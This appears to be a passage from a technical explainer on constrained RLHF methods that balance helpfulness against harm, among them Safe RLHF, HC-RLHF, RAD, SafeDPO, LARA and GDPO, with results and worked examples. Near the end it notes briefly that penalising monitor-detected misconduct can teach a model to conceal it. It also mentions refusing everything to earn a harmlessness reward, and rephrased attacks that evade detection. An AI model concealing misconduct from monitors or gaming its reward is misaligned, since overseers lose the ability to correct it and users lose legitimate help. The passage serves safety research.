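E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π, π_ref)

The second term penalises the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref. CPO uses the same measure to limit each update, but here the reference is always the model at the start of training. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards text that scores well with the reward model but reads badly. The penalty has a fixed weight β and discourages drift without forbidding any response, so it is a soft constraint.

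Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the delivery robot's reference policy took each route half the time, the penalty would have the same effect as the entropy bonus that stopped the robot from jumping between routes.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

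Standard RLHF uses one reward model for everything people want, but helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) kept helpfulness as the reward and made harmlessness a constraint.

Their annotators first label each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation or self-harm. The annotators then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Asking separately made them agree with each other more often, 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

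The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model that gives more harmful responses a higher cost. Rankings alone determine only the differences between costs, so a limit on the cost would have no clear meaning. Dai and colleagues also use the safety labels, which push the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. They set the limit to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. The penalty weight follows a version of the primal-dual update:

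ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

Here α is the step size, and the algorithm estimates J_C with a moving average of recent costs. The logarithm keeps λ positive, so the update doesn't need a floor at zero. As in PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm divides the objective by 1 + λ. It also subtracts half of the KL penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost, so that after the division the penalty for moving away from the reference model has the same weight at every λ.

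### What the first experiment found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated the whole process three times. From the second round, researchers also tested the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) and added the successful ones to the training prompts.

Human judges found 53.1 per cent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5 per cent of the final model's. The final model's Elo rating, a score based on pairwise comparisons, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These gains correspond to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original model on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness.

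The improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round also added new prompts and labels. Two other comparisons isolate parts of the method. Using the first-round responses, conventional RLHF based on a single preference label improved helpfulness, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the weight that changed during training, as judged by GPT-4.

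In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final value of λ should give the same policy, because the KL penalty leaves only one best policy for each weight. The test therefore shows that Safe RLHF found a good trade-off without a search over weights, though some fixed weight might do at least as well.

### Testing the limit before release

A model that meets its limit on the training prompts may exceed it on others. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which holds back some prompts for a final test. During training it uses a pessimistic constraint:

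average cost + K · standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit

K depends on the required confidence, the batch size and the number of prompts held back. After training, the method calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost over the held-back prompts. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns no model, and the developer may go back to the reference model. With 4,000 held-back prompts, a standard deviation in cost of 10 and a permitted failure probability of 10 per cent, the measured average must be at least 0.2 below the limit.

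The proof bounds the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. It assumes that the measured average follows a normal distribution, a reasonable approximation when there are many prompts, and that the mix of prompts stays the same after release.

HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model in 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent. However, every candidate passed the final test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In a comparison with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF did not meet the two strictest, −9 and −12.

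GPT-4 also compared the two methods on 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons and lost 29 on harmlessness, and won 55 and lost 30 on helpfulness. A stricter limit cannot raise the highest achievable average reward, so the gain in helpfulness probably came from how training went, not from the constraint.

### Limits on the whole range of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called RAD to protect against rare, severe harms. RAD compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. In effect, it sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. The average reduction, counting only the ranks where the new model has the lower cost, must be at least some number κ. The designer can give more weight to the highest costs, as CVaR does.

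This constraint ignores the ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose every response of the reference model has a cost of 0, while the new model's costs are −20 for half its responses and 20 for the rest. With increases counted as zero, the average reduction is 10, which satisfies the value of κ used in the experiments, although half the responses have become much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if such cost increases vanish, and that these increases typically shrink towards zero during training.

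The model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, using three random seeds. The cost model rated 55 per cent of the reference model's responses as safe, and 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's. GPT-4o-mini then compared RAD with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The last two columns show how often it judged RAD's response less harmful or more harmful. The other comparisons were ties.

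| Weighting of the costs in RAD | Rated safe by the cost model | Less harmful | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the worst share (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising, Wang's formula | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Around a single rank (value at risk) | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |

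Two of the seven versions produced fewer responses rated safe than Safe RLHF did. Equal weighting brought no clear benefit, which suggests that the gains come from emphasising high costs rather than from comparing distributions as such. The exponential and power weightings had the clearest lead on HarmBench and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, while the CVaR version was less helpful.

### Training directly on preferences

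Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best policy under a KL penalty has a known form, so the reward of a response can be written as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the preference formula and trains the model to predict people's choices with supervised learning.

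SafeDPO adds safety by editing the data. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, SafeDPO swaps the two responses whenever people preferred an unsafe one to a safe one. It also requires an extra margin between the responses when only one is safe, which *BSO* calls a heuristic that does not follow from the optimisation objective. The method is simple, but it ranks a safe response above an unsafe one no matter how unhelpful the safe one is. The designer can change the margin but has no explicit limit to tighten or relax.

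C-DPO, the method Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) propose in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, keeps the limit. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), it combines DPO with dual gradient descent, so a penalty weight still balances helpfulness against safety. Liu and colleagues report that C-DPO achieves significantly higher rewards than a Safe RLHF method under the same constraint.

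Methods with a weight that changes during training may never settle on a policy, which is a problem because developers release the model they have when training ends. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* addresses this with an algorithm that takes two steps per round. It makes a trial update of the policy and the weight, then returns to where it started and makes the real update using the trial values.

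If the policy can take any form, the last iterate converges to the best feasible policy. For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the last iterate comes close. The remaining error depends on the estimates and on which policies the network can represent. The proof also requires the reference model to give every possible response a probability above some minimum.

### Choosing the trade-off after training

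Retraining a model every time the safety policy changes is expensive. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and apply the penalty when it responds. In the simplest version of their method, LARA, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest penalised reward, r − λc. The method also needs a way to find λ.

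For example, suppose the reference model responds to a prompt with a full answer half the time and a refusal the other half of the time. The full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With β = 1, the best policies for three penalty weights are as follows.

| Penalty weight λ | Share of full answers | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
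| 0 | 88% | 2.76 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.24 | −1.52 |

The KL penalty makes the average cost fall smoothly as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ that just meets the limit. For a limit of 0, that λ is 0.5. The search can reuse one set of responses from the reference model for every λ it tries, weighting each response in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β) among the responses to the same prompt.

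Chittepu and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the right weight as the number of prompts and responses grows. Their bound is too loose to show how many are needed. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers weights up to 2, the bound requires about 670 billion responses per prompt to reduce just one of its error terms to 0.1. In practice, a small set of prompts was enough. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search chose a weight of 0.6. With smaller weights the model exceeded the limit, and with larger ones it met the limit but was less helpful than it could have been.

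On 1,024 test prompts, separate reward and cost models rated LARA's responses as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off. But when GPT-4o-mini did the rating, raising λ from 0 to 2 hardly changed LARA's helpfulness or harmlessness scores. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely distinguish the two qualities. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models.

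That may be the explanation, but the same pattern would appear if a higher λ mainly selected responses that score well on the cost model without being noticeably safer. Human ratings could help distinguish these explanations. LARA also needs more computation per answer, since the model generates several responses for each one it delivers.

### Adding several rewards together

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for correct answers, the right format and short responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes the usual approach as adding the rewards together and applying group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Developers may also set the weights by hand, which Dai and colleagues say was necessary for Meta's Llama 2.

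GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average total reward from each response's total, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division can erase important differences. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, their normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both, the scores are the same.

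*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two further problems. The reward with the largest scale dominates the total, regardless of its importance. When one reward rises as another falls, the total may hardly vary, so dividing by its small standard deviation magnifies noise. A well-chosen safety penalty can cause the second problem, because at the right λ the gain in reward from a riskier response roughly equals its penalty.

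GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them. In the example, the scores become −1.41 and 1.41 if the second response earns both rewards, and stay at −0.71 and 0.71 if it earns only one. In a test where a small model learned to call software tools, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and the share of correctly formatted responses from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without the division, a variant they say DeepSeek-V3.2 uses, but the model trained with it never learned the format.

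However, normalising reward and cost separately changes the effective penalty weight from λ to λσ_r/σ_c, where σ_r and σ_c are the standard deviations of reward and cost within a group. With λ = 2 and σ_r = 1, that weight is 8 for a prompt where σ_c is 0.25, but only 1 where σ_c is 2. This is a drawback for safety limits because each unit of cost counts least on the prompts where responses differ most in harm. Adjusting λ during training can correct the average cost but not this imbalance between prompts.

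Weights can also fail because one reward is easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from the AIME competition, GDPO reduced the share of responses over this limit from 85.6 to 0.2 per cent, but accuracy fell from 55.4 to 53.1 per cent. Halving the weight on the length reward hardly changed the share of overlong responses, because short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones. The share changed clearly only when the weight was reduced to a quarter.

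Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent, with 12.3 per cent of responses over the length limit, and lowering the weight now had the expected effect. A model can also earn a harmlessness reward easily, by refusing everything. The same remedy would be risky there, because a model that earned no harmlessness reward for refusing would have little reason to refuse a dangerous request.

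Other methods change the weights during training. *SAW* (2026) adapts them to the stage of training, since some rewards level off long before others. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* gradually increases the influence of one reward. These schedules can help a model learn, but they do not set a limit on acceptable harm.

### What if the cost model is wrong?

Methods that limit a learned cost depend on the accuracy of the cost model. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model's rankings of pairs of test responses matched the annotators' only 74 to 76 per cent of the time. It correctly classified responses as safe or unsafe 96 per cent of the time in the first round and about 85 per cent in the next two. Training can make these errors worse, because it favours responses with a low predicted cost, including harmful ones that the cost model misjudges. The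 final test in HC-RLHF would not reveal these errors, since it uses the same cost model.

Safe RLHF has two defences. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of response that people have already labelled, and people label the current model's responses in each new round. Human judges found a low share of harmful responses, which suggests that these defences worked on the prompts tested. Dai and colleagues still recommend additional checks before and after the model responds.

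Another defence is to plan for errors in the objective. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy against the worst objective in a chosen set around the estimated one. If the cost model gives a response a cost of 0.8 and the designer trusts that figure to within 0.3, training could treat the cost as 1.1. This protects only against errors within the chosen set, and if the cost model misses a harm completely, the error could fall far outside it.

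Penalising misconduct that a monitor detects can also teach a model to conceal it.

### Rare dangers and unfamiliar prompts

In the example with a full answer and a refusal, a weight of 0.5 meets the limit of 0 exactly, yet half the responses are harmful, because each refusal has a cost of −2, which offsets the cost of a harmful answer. Across prompts, many safe responses can likewise offset a few very harmful ones. A stricter limit, like the −3 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, leaves less room for such cases. Giving more weight to high costs, as some versions of RAD do, targets very harmful responses more directly. Neither method guarantees a safe response to any particular prompt.

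Users also choose their own prompts, so an attacker who finds one that produces a harmful answer can use it repeatedly, however rare it was in training. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that its guarantee may weaken when users rephrase requests to evade detection. LARA's penalty weight can also be wrong if the prompts used to choose it differ from those the model later receives. Its developers suggest repeating the calculation on random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher weights, but they have not analysed how well this works.

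There is some evidence that training under a limit carries over to new prompts. In the HarmBench test, GPT-4o-mini judged responses from the model trained with Safe RLHF less harmful than the reference model's in 68.1 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 11.5 per cent. But a less harmful response may still be harmful, and the trained model was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

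Safe RLHF also covers only single exchanges, but a user may reach a harmful answer over several. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a continuing conversation as a CMDP and presents two algorithms that don't fit a reward model, with proofs that both converge. The constraint limits discounted cost, so harm late in a long conversation counts for less.
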